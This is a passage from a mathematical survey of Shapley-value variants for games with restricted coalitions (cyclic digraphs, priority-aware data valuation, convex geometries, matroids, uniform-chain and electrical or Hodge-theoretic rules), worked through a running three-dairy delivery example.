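Béal and colleagues characterise the rule with efficiency, additivity and three other axioms. The equality axiom requires equal payoffs when all feasible coalitions are worth 0, and together with the first two axioms it makes the worths of infeasible coalitions irrelevant. The other two axioms treat null players and interchangeable players as Shapley did, but only in games where every coalition already has the worth of its closure. This restriction allows the payment to dairy 1. The characterisation resembles Shapley's in form, but its null-player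 axiom no longer covers players who contribute nothing to any feasible coalition.

### Digraphs with cycles

A precedence constraint cannot contain a cycle, because each player on the cycle would have to wait for another. In 2016, Anna Khmelnitskaya, Özer Selçuk and Dolf Talman introduced a Shapley value for directed graph games that allows cycles. Khatri (2018) explains their idea in *The Shapley Value of Cyclic Digraph Games*. Player i dominates player j in a coalition if a directed path inside the coalition leads from i to j and none leads back. A player may join as long as nobody already present would dominate him in the enlarged coalition. The rule averages marginal contributions over all orders in which every player meets this condition when joining. On a digraph without cycles, these are the orders in which subordinates join before their superiors, so the rule coincides with the precedence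 Shapley value.

In the cycle with arcs from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1, if player 1 joins first, player 2 cannot join next, because 1 dominates 2 in {1,2}. Player 3 can, because the arc between them runs from 3 to 1. Player 2 can then join last, because no player dominates another in the full cycle. The possible orders are 1-3-2, 2-1-3 and 3-2-1. With the worths of the unrestricted line game, the dairies receive (6, 12, 6). Reversing all the arcs gives the other three orders and the payoffs (4, 10, 10).

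All eight coalitions can form in this example, but only nine of the twelve arcs between them are available. Describing the restriction therefore requires listing the possible steps from one coalition to the next, not just the feasible coalitions.

Khatri proves that on a directed cycle of n players, everyone receives an equal share if a coalition's worth depends only on its size. The proof shows that there are exactly n possible orders and that, across them, each player occupies each position once. The result is a useful check but does little to distinguish this rule from others, since any efficient rule that treats rotations of the cycle alike would also divide the total equally.

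On rooted trees, a condition on deleted arcs can replace both linearity and the null-player axiom. Khmelnitskaya, in *Values for rooted-tree and sink-tree digraph games and sharing a river*, requires component efficiency and successor equivalence. Under successor equivalence, deleting the arc from i to j leaves the payoffs of j and everyone below j unchanged. After the deletion, j's branch becomes a separate component, so its members' payoffs must sum to the worth of the branch, and must have done so before the deletion too. As with the average tree solution, this gives one independent equation per player.

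The resulting rule uses a fixed root, and the average tree solution is its average over all roots. The rule gives the dividend of every connected coalition to the member nearest the root. If dairy 1 is the root of the road, the payoffs are (12, 12, 0). Khmelnitskaya warns that with such extreme divisions, a player who is needed to form a coalition but gets none of its dividend may block it in practice.

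### Precedence with weights

In data valuation, the players are training examples for a machine-learning model, and the worth of a set of examples is the performance of a model trained on it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, consider examples copied or altered from others. Suppose example 3 is an exact copy of example 1, and either one alone raises performance by 1. The ordinary Shapley value gives each half of the credit, which rewards copying. If the original must precede the copy, the original receives all the credit.

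The priority-aware value combines such constraints with a positive weight λᵢ for each player, which can reflect trust, legal risk or the cost of collecting the data. Like the weighted Shapley value, it builds an order from back to front, and a larger weight tends to move a player later. Let Sₜ be the first t players in an admissible order, and let M(Sₜ) be the members of Sₜ who could have joined last. The probability of the order is proportional to the product, over all positions t, of

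|M(Sₜ)| · λᵢ / (sum of λₖ over k in M(Sₜ)),

where i is the player in position t. The factor |M(Sₜ)| makes all admissible orders equally likely when the weights are equal, so the precedence Shapley value is a special case. Without it, the orders 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-1-3 would have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 even with equal weights.

If dairy 2 has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, the three orders have probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the payoffs are (1, 14, 9). Dairies 2 and 3 are now equally likely to come last, whereas with equal weights the odds were 1:2. The weights therefore do not directly give the odds of coming last.

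The first part of the uniqueness theorem for this rule shows that any rule satisfying efficiency, linearity, the null-player axiom, monotonicity and maximal support is an average over admissible orders. Maximal support requires that only the top members of a feasible coalition receive anything in its unanimity game. Lee and colleagues need this condition because their games assign a worth to every subset, so a player counts as null only if he adds nothing to any subset, feasible or not.

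The second part selects one probability distribution over the orders. It assumes the general product form shown above, then requires proportionality to the weights and equal probabilities when the weights are equal. These conditions concern how the orders arise and have no direct meaning in terms of payoffs, so the theorem is less helpful than Shapley's for deciding whether the resulting division is fair.

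Lee and colleagues estimate the value by sampling orders of the players. They swap neighbouring players at random and accept or reject each swap so that the orders appear with the right frequencies. They test the method on two image collections and on census records, where the players are the variables used for prediction. They also recommend varying one player's weight while holding the others fixed, to find examples whose credit depends heavily on a judgement about trust.

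## Convex geometries, matroids and augmenting systems, 1998 to 2009

Most of the models so far derive the feasible coalitions from a partition, a graph or a digraph on the players, and each covers only some families. No player digraph produces the connected coalitions on the dairies' road, and families in which some player cannot form a coalition alone do not come from any communication graph. From 1998, Jesús Mario Bilbao of the University of Seville and several co-authors dropped the graph and put conditions on the feasible family itself. They chose conditions from combinatorics that let players join one at a time. Most of Weber's argument still works under these conditions, but symmetry no longer selects a single rule, so they replaced symmetry with axioms based on counting chains.

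### Conditions on the family itself

Paul Edelman and Robert Jamison introduced convex geometries in 1985 as an abstract version of convex sets. A family that contains ∅ is a convex geometry if it meets two conditions:

- the intersection of any two feasible coalitions is feasible;
- every feasible coalition except N can admit some player and remain feasible.

The line game's family qualifies. The only two feasible coalitions that overlap without one containing the other are {1,2} and {2,3}, and their intersection, {2}, is feasible. The second condition also holds: any player can join ∅, player 2 can join {1} or {3}, either neighbour can join {2}, and the missing player can join either feasible pair. "Convex" here means "without gaps", so a coalition containing dairies 1 and 3 must also contain dairy 2. *Axioms for the Shapley value on convex geometries* (Bilbao, 1998) applied the model to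 voting power in the Council of Ministers of the European Union.

Antimatroids, which Robert Dilworth introduced in 1940, reverse both conditions. The union of any two feasible coalitions is feasible, and every non-empty feasible coalition can lose some player and remain feasible. Honda and Grabisch (2007), in *Entropy of capacities on lattices and set systems*, give the example

{∅, {1}, {3}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3}, N}.

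Here player 2 could be a trainee who needs at least one of two supervisors, as in the disjunctive permission model. These seven coalitions are the complements of the seven in the line game. In general, the complements of the coalitions in a convex geometry form an antimatroid, and reversing a joining order of one family gives a joining order of the other.

Bilbao (2003), in *Cooperative games under augmenting systems*, wanted one structure that would cover both antimatroids and communication graphs. The connected coalitions of a graph need not have connected unions, so he required less. In an augmenting system, which must also contain ∅:

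- two feasible coalitions with a common member have a feasible union;
- if a feasible coalition S lies strictly inside a feasible coalition T, some player in T but not in S can join S.

The idea behind the first condition is that the common member acts as an intermediary between the two groups. In *A value for games restricted by augmenting systems*, Algaba, Bilbao and Slikker (2010) describe four players, where every pair except 1 and 4 can deal directly. Selling requires a licence, and only players 1 and 4 have one. A coalition is feasible if it is connected and includes a licence holder. The family is not an antimatroid, since {1} and {4} are feasible but {1,4} is not. It is not a convex geometry either, because {1,2} and {2,4} are feasible but their intersection, {2}, has no licence. No communication graph produces it, because every one-player coalition is connected in a graph, while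 {2} and {3} are not feasible here.

The broadest of these classes is the regular set system, in which every arc of the coalition digraph adds exactly one player. Honda and Grabisch prove that every convex geometry is regular. Suppose an arc from A to B added two or more players. We can start from A and add players one at a time until N forms. The part of each coalition that lies in B grows from A to B by at most one player per step, so at some point it contains all but one of B's members. It is then a feasible coalition strictly between A and B, so no arc can join them, which is a contradiction. Taking complements gives the same result for antimatroids.

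Grabisch shows that the augmenting systems containing N are exactly the regular families in which overlapping feasible coalitions have a feasible union. Every antimatroid containing N is therefore an augmenting system, but some convex geometries are not. In one such geometry, players 1, 2 and 3 stand at the corners of a triangle and player 4 stands inside it. A coalition is feasible if it includes every player in its convex hull, so only {1,2,3} is infeasible. The feasible coalitions {1,2} and {2,3} share player 2, but their union is {1,2,3}.

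| Feasible family | Convex geometry | Antimatroid | Augmenting system | Regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line game | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Trainee with two supervisors | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Player 1 must precede player 3, player 2 free | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Four players, two licences | no | no | yes | yes |
| Triangle with player 4 inside | yes | no | no | yes |
| Only the orders 1-3-4-2 and 2-3-4-1 | no | no | no | yes |

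### Weber's argument with coalitions missing

*Probabilistic values on convex geometries* (1998) extended Weber's work to convex geometries and obtained, as he had, several probabilistic values and one Shapley value. Most steps work on any regular family. A linear rule gives player i one coefficient for each non-empty feasible coalition. If T and T∪{i} are both feasible, the cancellation argument leaves a single coefficient for the arc between them. If only one of the two is feasible, i is null in that coalition's indicator game, so i's coefficient for it is zero. Since each arc adds one player, a linear rule that satisfies the null-player axiom has one coefficient per arc.

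Because the coalition {1,3} is infeasible, every linear rule that satisfies the null-player axiom gives v(N) a coefficient of zero in dairy 2's payoff. If the joint profit of the three dairies rose from 24 to 1,000, dairy 2's payoff would therefore stay the same.

The dummy axiom needs more care than the null-player axiom because it refers to v({i}), and {i} may be infeasible. In the licence example, player 2 has no worth of its own to compare with its contributions. Efficiency still makes the coefficients on i's arcs sum to 1, because it turns the coefficients into a unit flow, which must move from coalitions without i to coalitions with i. Monotonicity makes the flow non-negative, and a non-negative unit flow is a mixture of maximal chains. On a regular family, these axioms therefore lead to random-order values, as in Weber's theorem, but only feasible orders can have positive probability.

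Symmetry is where the argument breaks down. With all coalitions feasible, any two coalitions of the same size are alike. On the line, {1} and {3} are alike but {2} is different. The effect shows up in the number of free parameters:

| Axioms imposed | All eight coalitions | Line game's family |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | 21 | 18 |
| and null-player axiom | 12 | 9 |
| and efficiency | 5 | 3 |
| and symmetry | 0 | 1 |

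The remaining parameter is the probability p of the order 1-2-3. By symmetry 3-2-1 has the same probability, and the orders 2-1-3 and 2-3-1 each have probability 1/2 − p. In the line game the payoffs are

(9 − 6p, 18p, 15 − 12p).

If dairy 2 always comes first, p = 0 and the payoffs are (9, 0, 15). If it always comes second, p = 1/2 and they are (6, 9, 9). All the rules in between satisfy linearity, efficiency, symmetry, monotonicity and the null-player axiom, so selecting one of them requires another axiom.

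### Two axioms that count chains

*Quasi-Owen Value for Games on Augmenting Systems with a Coalition Structure* (Tang, Li and Meng, 2023) reports that Bilbao used a chain axiom as the additional axiom for convex geometries in 1998, and that *The Shapley value on convex geometries* (Bilbao and Edelman, 2000) used hierarchical strength instead. *Axiomatizations of the Shapley value for games on augmenting systems* (Bilbao and Ordóñez, 2009) extended both axioms to augmenting systems.

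The hierarchical strength axiom is Faigle and Kern's axiom for precedence constraints, with maximal chains in place of admissible orders. It requires the members of a feasible coalition to divide the worth of its unanimity game in proportion to their strengths. A member's strength is the fraction of maximal chains in which that member is the last of the coalition to join. On the line, player 1 joins after player 2 in three of the four chains, so in {1,2} player 1 has strength 3/4 and player 2 has 1/4. Similarly, in {2,3} player 3 has strength 3/4 and player 2 has 1/4. In N, players 1 and 3 are each last in half of the chains, and player 2 is never last. The uniqueness proof is the same as under precedence constraints.

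The chain axiom uses indicator games. Write c(S) for the number of directed paths from ∅ to S in the coalition digraph, and call a member of S extreme if S remains feasible when that member leaves. For every non-empty feasible S and all extreme members i and j of S, the axiom requires

c(S∖{i}) · φⱼ(δ_S) = c(S∖{j}) · φᵢ(δ_S),

where δ_S is the indicator game of S. An extreme member's payoff in this game is the coefficient on the arc from S∖{i} to S. So the axiom requires the coefficients on the arcs into S to be proportional to the number of paths that reach the start of each arc.

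Linearity, the null-player axiom and efficiency then determine every coefficient, working down from N. The arcs into N carry a total of 1, and the axiom divides this in the ratio of the path counts, so the arc from N∖{i} carries c(N∖{i})/c(N). At each smaller coalition, the balance condition makes the total on the incoming arcs equal to the total already found on the outgoing arcs, and the axiom divides it again. Write c(T,N) for the number of paths from T to N. Each arc from S to S∪{i} ends up with the coefficient

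c(S) · c(S∪{i}, N) / c(N).

The numerator counts the maximal chains through the arc, since any path up to S can combine with any path from S∪{i} to N. The denominator counts all maximal chains. This is the uniform-chain rule, which gives every maximal chain the same probability and pays expected marginal contributions:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [c(S) · c(S∪{i}, N) / c(N)] · [v(S∪{i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over the feasible coalitions S that i can join.

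Two of the line's four maximal chains start with dairy 2, and one each starts with dairies 1 and 3. The coefficients for the line game are:

| Arc | Chains through it | Coefficient | Marginal contribution | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ to {1} | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 to dairy 1 |
| ∅ to {2} | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 to dairy 2 |
| ∅ to {3} | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 to dairy 3 |
| {1} to {1,2} | 1 | 1/4 | 6 | 1.5 to dairy 2 |
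| {2} to {1,2} | 1 | 1/4 | 6 | 1.5 to dairy 1 |
| {2} to {2,3} | 1 | 1/4 | 12 | 3 to dairy 3 |
| {3} to {2,3} | 1 | 1/4 | 12 | 3 to dairy 2 |
| {1,2} to N | 2 | 1/2 | 18 | 9 to dairy 3 |
| {2,3} to N | 2 | 1/2 | 12 | 6 to dairy 1 |

The payoffs are (7.5, 4.5, 12), which is the case p = 1/4. The strengths give the same payoffs, since dairy 1, for example, gets 3/4 of the dividend of {1,2}, which is 6, and half of the dividend of N, which is also 6. Myerson's rule gave (5, 11, 8), so dairy 2 now receives less than half as much.

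Neither axiom gives an independent reason to treat chains equally, since both contain counts of chains. Another reasonable lottery gives every player who can join next an equal chance at each step. Dairy 2 then starts with probability 1/3 rather than 1/2, so p = 1/3 and the payoffs are (7, 6, 11). The resulting rule satisfies the same five standard axioms. The two lotteries agree when all coalitions are feasible, so the ordinary Shapley value doesn't require a choice between them.

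### When the grand coalition cannot form

In a matroid, another structure from combinatorics, every subset of a feasible coalition is feasible. Also, if S and T are feasible and T has more members, some player in T but not in S can join S to form a feasible coalition. If the grand coalition N were feasible, every coalition would be, so a matroid restricts cooperation only when N is infeasible.

Suppose dairies 1 and 3 are rivals who refuse to take part in the same delivery round. The feasible family is then

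{∅, {1}, {2}, {3}, {1,2}, {2,3}},

which is the line game's family without N. It is a matroid. Linearity and the null-player axiom still give one coefficient per arc, by the argument above, but chains now end at {1,2} or {2,3}. The efficiency axiom no longer makes sense, because it refers to v(N).

Bilbao, Driessen and colleagues (2001), in *The Shapley value for games on matroids*, extended the Shapley value to this setting and introduced a class of rules called quasi-probabilistic values. One way to replace efficiency is to give each maximal feasible coalition a probability and require the payoffs to add up to the expected worth. Suppose {1,2} has probability q and {2,3} has probability 1 − q, and that both joining orders within a pair are equally likely. The payoffs are

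(3q, 6 − 3q, 6 − 6q).

With q = 1/2, the dairies receive (1.5, 4.5, 3), which adds up to 9, the average of 6 and 12. The coefficients on dairy 1's arcs now sum to 1/2, because it takes part only half the time. If dairies 2 and 3 are sure to form the more profitable pair, the payoffs change to (0, 6, 6). Shapley's axioms do not determine q, because it depends on the coalition the players are likely to form.

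Augmenting systems can also lack N, but this causes less difficulty because two maximal feasible coalitions cannot overlap. If they did, their union would be feasible and larger. Efficiency can therefore apply to each maximal coalition separately, as in Aumann and Drèze's partitions. In the matroid, both pairs include dairy 2, so they cannot both form.

*Cooperative games on simplicial complexes* (2020) extends the quasi-probabilistic values from matroids to simplicial complexes, and a companion paper, *Probabilistic values for simplicial complexes* (2020), defines probabilistic values and Shapley values in the same setting. In a simplicial complex, as in a matroid, every subset of a feasible coalition is feasible, but the matroid condition about exchanging players need not hold, so maximal coalitions can differ in size. If dairy 2 refused to work with either neighbour but dairies 1 and 3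 would cooperate, the maximal coalitions would be {2} and {1,3}. Rodriguez Gomez, Sanchez and Jimenez-Losada (2024), in *A value for cooperative games on simplicial complexes with a filtration*, add a filtration, which is a nested sequence of such complexes.

### Objections to averaging over feasible orders

The uniform-chain formula is older than the combinatorial models. *The value in games with restricted cooperation* (Calvo and Gutiérrez-López, 2015) traces it to 1976 work by Edna Loehman and Andrew Whinston, notes that it reappears in a 2013 model of political parties ordered along a line, and raises two objections to the formula.

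One objection is that the formula often does not apply. It requires an order of all the players in which every coalition along the way is feasible. No such order exists when two players are incompatible, when teams have a fixed size, or in a pure bargaining problem with three or more players, where players can only act alone or all together. This objection depends partly on how a step is defined. The matroid example shows that chains can stop before N, and in the bargaining problem the coalition digraph still has chains, but several players join at once along some arcs. The formula for single joinings does not determine how such a group should divide its contribution.

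Their other objection is to payoffs that the formula does produce. Player 1 is an expert worker who earns 1 alone, 3 with either of two apprentices (players 2 and 3) and 4 with both. The apprentices earn nothing without the expert. With all coalitions feasible, the Shapley value is (8/3, 2/3, 2/3). Suppose a regulator, to protect customers from swindlers, allows only coalitions that contain the expert. The players can then join in only two orders, 1-2-3 and 1-3-2, and the uniform-chain payoffs are (1, 3/2, 3/2). The expert now gets the least, although the regulator has banned only coalitions that earned nothing.

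Calvo and Gutiérrez-López show that this pattern is general. Suppose that, in a monotone game, a group S and all its subsets earn nothing without outsiders. If those coalitions become infeasible, the members of S receive at least as much as before and the outsiders at most as much, because the joining orders that are ruled out are ones in which members of S joined early and added nothing.

Regions 1, 2 and 3 lie in that order along a river and can save money by sharing a harbour. Two neighbouring regions save 2 and all three save 7. As with the dairies, the two outer regions cannot form a coalition without the middle one. The Shapley value with v({1,3}) = 0 is (2, 3, 2), but the uniform-chain rule gives (3, 1, 3). The middle region therefore gets two thirds less under the uniform-chain rule, because the other two cannot cooperate without it.

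These examples are convincing, but equal weighting of chains does not cause the problem. In the expert's case, player 1 joins on only one arc, from ∅ to {1}, so every efficient marginalist rule pays exactly 1. On the line, no symmetric random-order value gives dairy 2 more than 9. In the licence example, suppose each player sells one unit worth 1 whenever the coalition has a licence. Every feasible joining then adds 1, so every efficient marginalist rule pays each of the four players 1, and the two licence holders get nothing extra. Algaba and colleagues instead apply the Shapley value to a restricted game that adds up the worths of a coalition's maximal feasible parts, which gives (4/3, 2/3, 2/3, 4/3). Paying the expert or the licence holders more therefore requires giving up the null-player axiom on the coalition digraph.

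Calvo and Gutiérrez-López do give it up. They calculate dividends from the feasible coalitions alone and divide each one equally among the coalition's members:

φᵢ(v) = Σ h_S / |S|, summed over the feasible coalitions S that contain i.

The rule is defined for any family of coalitions that contains ∅. It again gives the expert 8/3, and it gives the dairies (5, 11, 8), the same as Myerson's rule. One characterisation uses component efficiency and a version of Myerson's fairness, in which making a coalition infeasible changes the payoffs of all its members by the same amount. A second uses efficiency and balanced contributions.

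This version of efficiency requires the payoffs to add up to the sum of all feasible dividends, which equals v(N) when N is feasible. When N is infeasible, the sum may be more than the players can earn. If dairies 1 and 3 refuse to take part in the same round, dairy 2's pairs with them have dividends of 6 and 12, and the payoffs are (3, 9, 6), a total of 18. But the dairies can earn only 6 or 12, because dairy 2 can join only one of the pairs. The rule may still be useful as an index of power, where no money changes hands, but it cannot divide the dairies' profit.

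Equal division of dividends can also leave players worse off for being able to cooperate. In a five-player example from Calvo and Gutiérrez-López, allowing players 1 and 2 to form a coalition lowers both their payoffs whenever the pair earns more than player 1 does alone. The new coalition has a positive dividend, but it reduces the dividends of three larger coalitions that contain both players. Myerson's rule avoids this on communication graphs when separate coalitions never lose by merging.

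## Electrical currents and Hodge theory as sources of a unique rule, 2009 to 2022

On the dairies' road, linearity, the null-player axiom, efficiency and symmetry leave one number free, the probability p of the order 1-2-3. The axioms that count chains set p = 1/4, but they assume that all chains should have equal weight. *Values on regular games under Kirchhoff's laws* (Lange and Grabisch, 2009) proposed an axiom that gives p = 3/10 without counting chains. Together with efficiency, this axiom makes the weights of a rule behave like currents in an electrical circuit. Ten years later, Ari Stern and Alexander Tettenhorst got the same weights by fitting a function to each player's marginal contributions.

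### Equal sums along every chain

Lange and Grabisch study marginalist rules on regular families, where symmetry is a weak axiom. They wanted a replacement for it, and they found Faigle and Kern's hierarchical strength axiom hard to interpret.

Their regularity axiom concerns equidistributed games, in which v(S) = ν·|S| for some number ν, so that every joining adds the same amount. Take a maximal chain S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ from ∅ to N, and write λ(S,T) for the weight that the rule puts on the arc from S to T. The weighted contributions along the chain add up to

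m = Σ λ(Sₖ₋₁,Sₖ) · [v(Sₖ) − v(Sₖ₋₁)], summed over k = 1, …, n.

The axiom requires m to be the same for every maximal chain, in every equidistributed game. Since each bracket equals ν, the weights along every maximal chain must have the same sum.

In the circuit version of the coalition digraph, each coalition is a junction, each arc is a wire and each weight is the current in that wire. An extra wire carries a current of 1 from N back to ∅. Efficiency is then Kirchhoff's current law, by which the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it.

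Under Kirchhoff's voltage law, the voltage drops around any closed loop sum to zero. By Ohm's law, the drop along a wire is its resistance times its current. With the weights as currents, the voltage law therefore equates the sums of resistance times weight along different chains. The regularity axiom equates the sums of the weights themselves, so all resistances must be equal and can be set to 1.

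The axiom compares only complete chains, but it implies the voltage law for every loop of arcs. If two paths lead from ∅ to S, the same path can extend both to N, so their sums must be equal. This common sum is V(S), the voltage drop between ∅ and S. Every weight then satisfies λ(S,T) = V(T) − V(S), and these differences sum to zero around any loop.

### The currents on the road

For every coalition S except ∅ and N, the current law now requires V(S) to be the average of V over the neighbours of S, which are the coalitions one arc away in either direction.

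On the road, {1,2} and {2,3} have the same voltage drop c, because the network is unchanged when dairies 1 and 3 swap places. The neighbours of {1} are ∅ and {1,2}, so V({1}) = c/2, and V({3}) is the same. The neighbours of {2} are ∅, {1,2} and {2,3}, so V({2}) = 2c/3. The currents leaving ∅ add up to c/2 + 2c/3 + c/2 = 5c/3. This total must equal 1, so c = 0.6. The averaging condition at {1,2} then gives V(N) = 1.1.

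The currents from ∅ to {1}, {2} and {3} are therefore 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The arcs from {1} to {1,2} and from {3} to {2,3} carry 0.3 each, the two arcs leaving {2} carry 0.2 each, and the two arcs into N carry 0.5 each. The payoffs in the line game are

- dairy 1: 0.2 · 6 + 0.5 · 12 = 7.2;
- dairy 2: 0.3 · 6 + 0.3 · 12 = 5.4;
- dairy 3: 0.2 · 12 + 0.5 · 18 = 11.4.

The uniform-chain rule gives (7.5, 4.5, 12), so dairy 2 does slightly better here.

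Lange and Grabisch prove that every regular family has exactly one efficient marginalist rule that satisfies the axiom. Suppose V(∅) = 0 and V(N) = R for some positive R. A function with the averaging property takes its largest and smallest values at ∅ or N. If it took its largest value at another coalition, all the neighbours would have that value too, as would their neighbours, and so on until ∅ or N had it. The difference between two solutions also has the averaging property and is zero at ∅ and N, so it is zero everywhere. The system therefore has at most one solution, and because it has one linear equation for each unknown, it has exactly one. That solution is proportional to R, and a single value of R makes the current leaving ∅ equal to 1.

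When all coalitions are feasible, the Shapley weights solve this problem. They form a unit flow, and each weight depends only on the size of the coalition being joined. Every maximal chain passes through each size once, so the weights along every chain have the same sum. Since the solution is unique, the currents are the Shapley weights. For three players the sum is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 5/6, which is the resistance between opposite corners of a cube of unit resistors.

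On restricted families the current can flow backwards along an arc. Lange and Grabisch give an example with eight players, α, β, γ and 1 to 5. If α starts, players 1 to 5 must follow in that order, but if β starts, they can follow in any order. The many routes through β offer less resistance and carry about 70 per cent of the current. Near the top, some of this current flows back down the arc along which β joins {α,1,2,3,4,5}, so that arc has weight −14/557. Suppose a coalition is worth 1 if it contains those six players and at least one more, and 0 otherwise. No player ever lowers a coalition's worth by joining it, yet the rule allocates −14/557 to β.

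The rule is therefore not always a random-order value, and on such families it also violates strong monotonicity, the axiom in Young's theorem. It always satisfies a weaker condition, that no player loses if v(N) rises and no other worth changes, because V is largest at N and the weights on the arcs into N cannot be negative.

### Fitting a potential to each player's contributions

To record player i's contributions, Stern and Tettenhorst define dᵢv(S,T) as v(T) − v(S) on the arcs where i joins and 0 on all other arcs. If some function on the coalitions had these differences, its value at N would be an obvious payoff for i. Usually no such function exists, because a player's total along a chain depends on the chain. For example, dairy 2 adds 6 in the order 1-2-3 and nothing in the order 2-1-3.

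They therefore look for the best approximation, a game vᵢ with vᵢ(∅) = 0 that minimises

Σ [vᵢ(T) − vᵢ(S) − dᵢv(S,T)]², summed over all arcs from S to T,

and they pay player i the amount vᵢ(N). Setting the derivatives to zero gives one equation for each coalition S:

Σ [vᵢ(S) − vᵢ(T)] = Σ [v(S) − v(T)].

The left-hand sum runs over all neighbours T of S. The right-hand side includes only the neighbour that differs from S by player i, if that coalition is feasible. In matrix form, the equation is L·vᵢ = Lᵢ·v, where L is the graph's Laplacian matrix.

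The calculation splits dᵢv into two parts. The first consists of the differences of a potential, and the second is a remainder whose inflow equals its outflow at every coalition, like a current in a closed circuit. This is the simplest case of the Hodge decomposition, which W. V. D. Hodge developed in the 1930s for curved spaces.

For dairy 2 in the line game, the best-fitting potential is −0.6 at {1}, 3.6 at {2}, −3 at {3}, 4.8 at {1,2}, 6 at {2,3} and 5.4 at N.

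| Arc | Dairy 2's contribution | Difference in the fitted potential | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ to {1} | 0 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| ∅ to {2} | 0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| ∅ to {3} | 0 | −3 | 0.3 |
| {1} to {1,2} | 6 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| {2} to {1,2} | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| {2} to {2,3} | 0 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| {3} to {2,3} | 12 | 9 | 0.3 |
| {1,2} to N | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| {2,3} to N | 0 | −0.6 | 0.5 |

The value at N equals dairy 2's electrical payoff, and a short argument shows that this holds for every player and every regular family. Let r be the remainder, the second column minus the third, and let λ be the currents. Because λ(S,T) = V(T) − V(S), the sum Σ λ·r over all arcs equals the sum over coalitions of V(S) times the inflow of r minus its outflow. The remainder balances at every coalition, so this is zero. Hence

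Σ λ(S,T) · dᵢv(S,T) = Σ λ(S,T) · [vᵢ(T) − vᵢ(S)] = vᵢ(N) − vᵢ(∅) = vᵢ(N).

The second equality holds because λ is a unit flow, so vᵢ(S) cancels at every coalition except ∅ and N. The first sum is the electrical payoff. The remainder is zero by the voltage law, and the current law leaves only the value at N.

Stern and Tettenhorst also let some arcs count more than others by multiplying each arc's squared error by its own positive number w. The argument still works if each arc has resistance 1/w. In the glove game, setting w = 1/2 on the arc from ∅ to {1} represents a left-glove owner who is reluctant to join first. The owner's payoff rises from 2/3 to 13/17. Doubling the resistance of the arc from ∅ to {2} also raises dairy 2's payoff, from 5.4 to about 6.4, because the dairy less often joins when it adds nothing.

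If player 2 in the glove game refuses to be first, equal resistances give (1/2, 3/10, 1/5), and an equal average over the four feasible orders gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Stern and Tettenhorst point out that their method, solving a linear system, takes far less work than listing orders. The uniform-chain rule doesn't require listing orders either, because its path counts can be built up one arc at a time.

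### Why should the resistances be equal?

The voltage law by itself rules out very little, so the assumption of equal resistance needs a defence. For any efficient marginalist rule with positive weights, giving each arc the resistance 1/λ(S,T) makes the voltage drop 1 on every arc and n along every maximal chain, so both of Kirchhoff's laws hold. On the road, resistances of 4 on the arcs with weight 1/4 and 2 on the arcs with weight 1/2 produce the uniform-chain rule.

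Lange and Grabisch argue that in an equidistributed game the route from ∅ to N has no effect on how the worth grows, so the weighted total should not depend on the route. But no player receives that total as a payoff. Each player adds ν at every joining, and every efficient marginalist rule gives each player ν, whatever its weights. The payoffs in these games therefore cannot be used to judge one set of weights fairer than another.

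The axiom can be restated in terms of payoffs, because the weight on an arc is what the joining player receives in the indicator game of the coalition being formed. In the road example, one consequence is that the amount by which dairy 2's payoff exceeds dairy 1's in the indicator game of {1,2} must equal the difference between their payoffs in the indicator games of their own one-player coalitions. Both differences are 0.1 (0.3 − 0.2 and 0.4 − 0.3). This condition is at least about money, but it is hard to see why a dairy would insist on it.

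A more appealing defence comes from Thomson's principle in physics, by which current divides among paths in the way that loses the least energy. With equal resistances, the electrical weights therefore have the smallest sum of squares of any unit flow. In the road example, the sum for a symmetric rule is 10p² − 6p + 2, which is smallest at p = 3/10. The electrical rule spreads weight over the arcs as evenly as efficiency allows, whereas the uniform-chain rule spreads it evenly over the chains. If there is no reason to prefer one occasion for joining to another, evenness over arcs is a reasonable convention. However, it depends on measuring evenness by squares, and it gives a negative weight in the eight-player example.

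### A random walk through the coalitions

The fitted game vᵢ has a value at every coalition, not only at N. Lim (2021), in *A Hodge Theoretic Extension of Shapley Axioms*, proposed to treat vᵢ(S) as player i's fair share if cooperation stops at S, and characterised these shares when all coalitions are feasible. Write Φᵢ(S) for the share. The axioms are:

- Efficiency: the shares at each coalition S add up to v(S).
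- Symmetry: exchanging the roles of two players exchanges their shares.
- Null player: if i never changes any worth, everyone else's shares are the same as in the game without i, whether or not i is present. Efficiency then gives i zero.
- Linearity: as for payoffs, but at every coalition.
- Reflection: for any S without i and j, Φᵢ(S∪{i,j}) − Φᵢ(S∪{i}) = −[Φᵢ(S∪{j}) − Φᵢ(S)].

The first four conditions alone determine the shares at N, which are the Shapley value. Reflection is needed to determine the shares at smaller coalitions, and Lim admits that it may be the least intuitive of the five. In the glove game, player 1's shares at ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,2} are 0, 5/12, −5/24 and 5/8, and both sides of the reflection equation equal 5/24. If the squared errors on arcs leaving S are weighted by |S| + 1, the shares at N remain the Shapley value, but the two sides become 4/31 and 8/31, so reflection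 fails.

The axiom exists because players can leave as well as join. Reversing player i's presence at every point on any path between two coalitions gives a second path. Whenever i joins on one path, i leaves on the other, so the total change in worth due to i has the opposite sign. In the road example, this reversal often leads to a coalition that cannot form, such as {1,3} when dairy 1 is added to {3}. The axioms therefore do not carry over directly to restricted families.

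The probabilistic interpretation does carry over. *Hodge Allocation for Cooperative Rewards* (Lim, 2023) considers a random walk on any connected network. If the resistances are equal, the walk moves to each neighbour with equal probability. A player who joins or leaves is credited with the resulting change in worth, which may be negative. Player i's expected total credit by the time the walk first reaches S is vᵢ(S). In the proof, credits collected on loops cancel on average because the walk is equally likely to go round a loop in either direction.

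The walk on the dairies' road is at ∅ an average of 3.3 times before it reaches N, counting the start. On average, it moves 1.1 times from ∅ to {2} and 0.7 times back, and the difference is the current of 0.4. The walk takes 11.6 steps on average, although three joinings would be enough. This is a far-fetched description of dairies setting up a delivery round.

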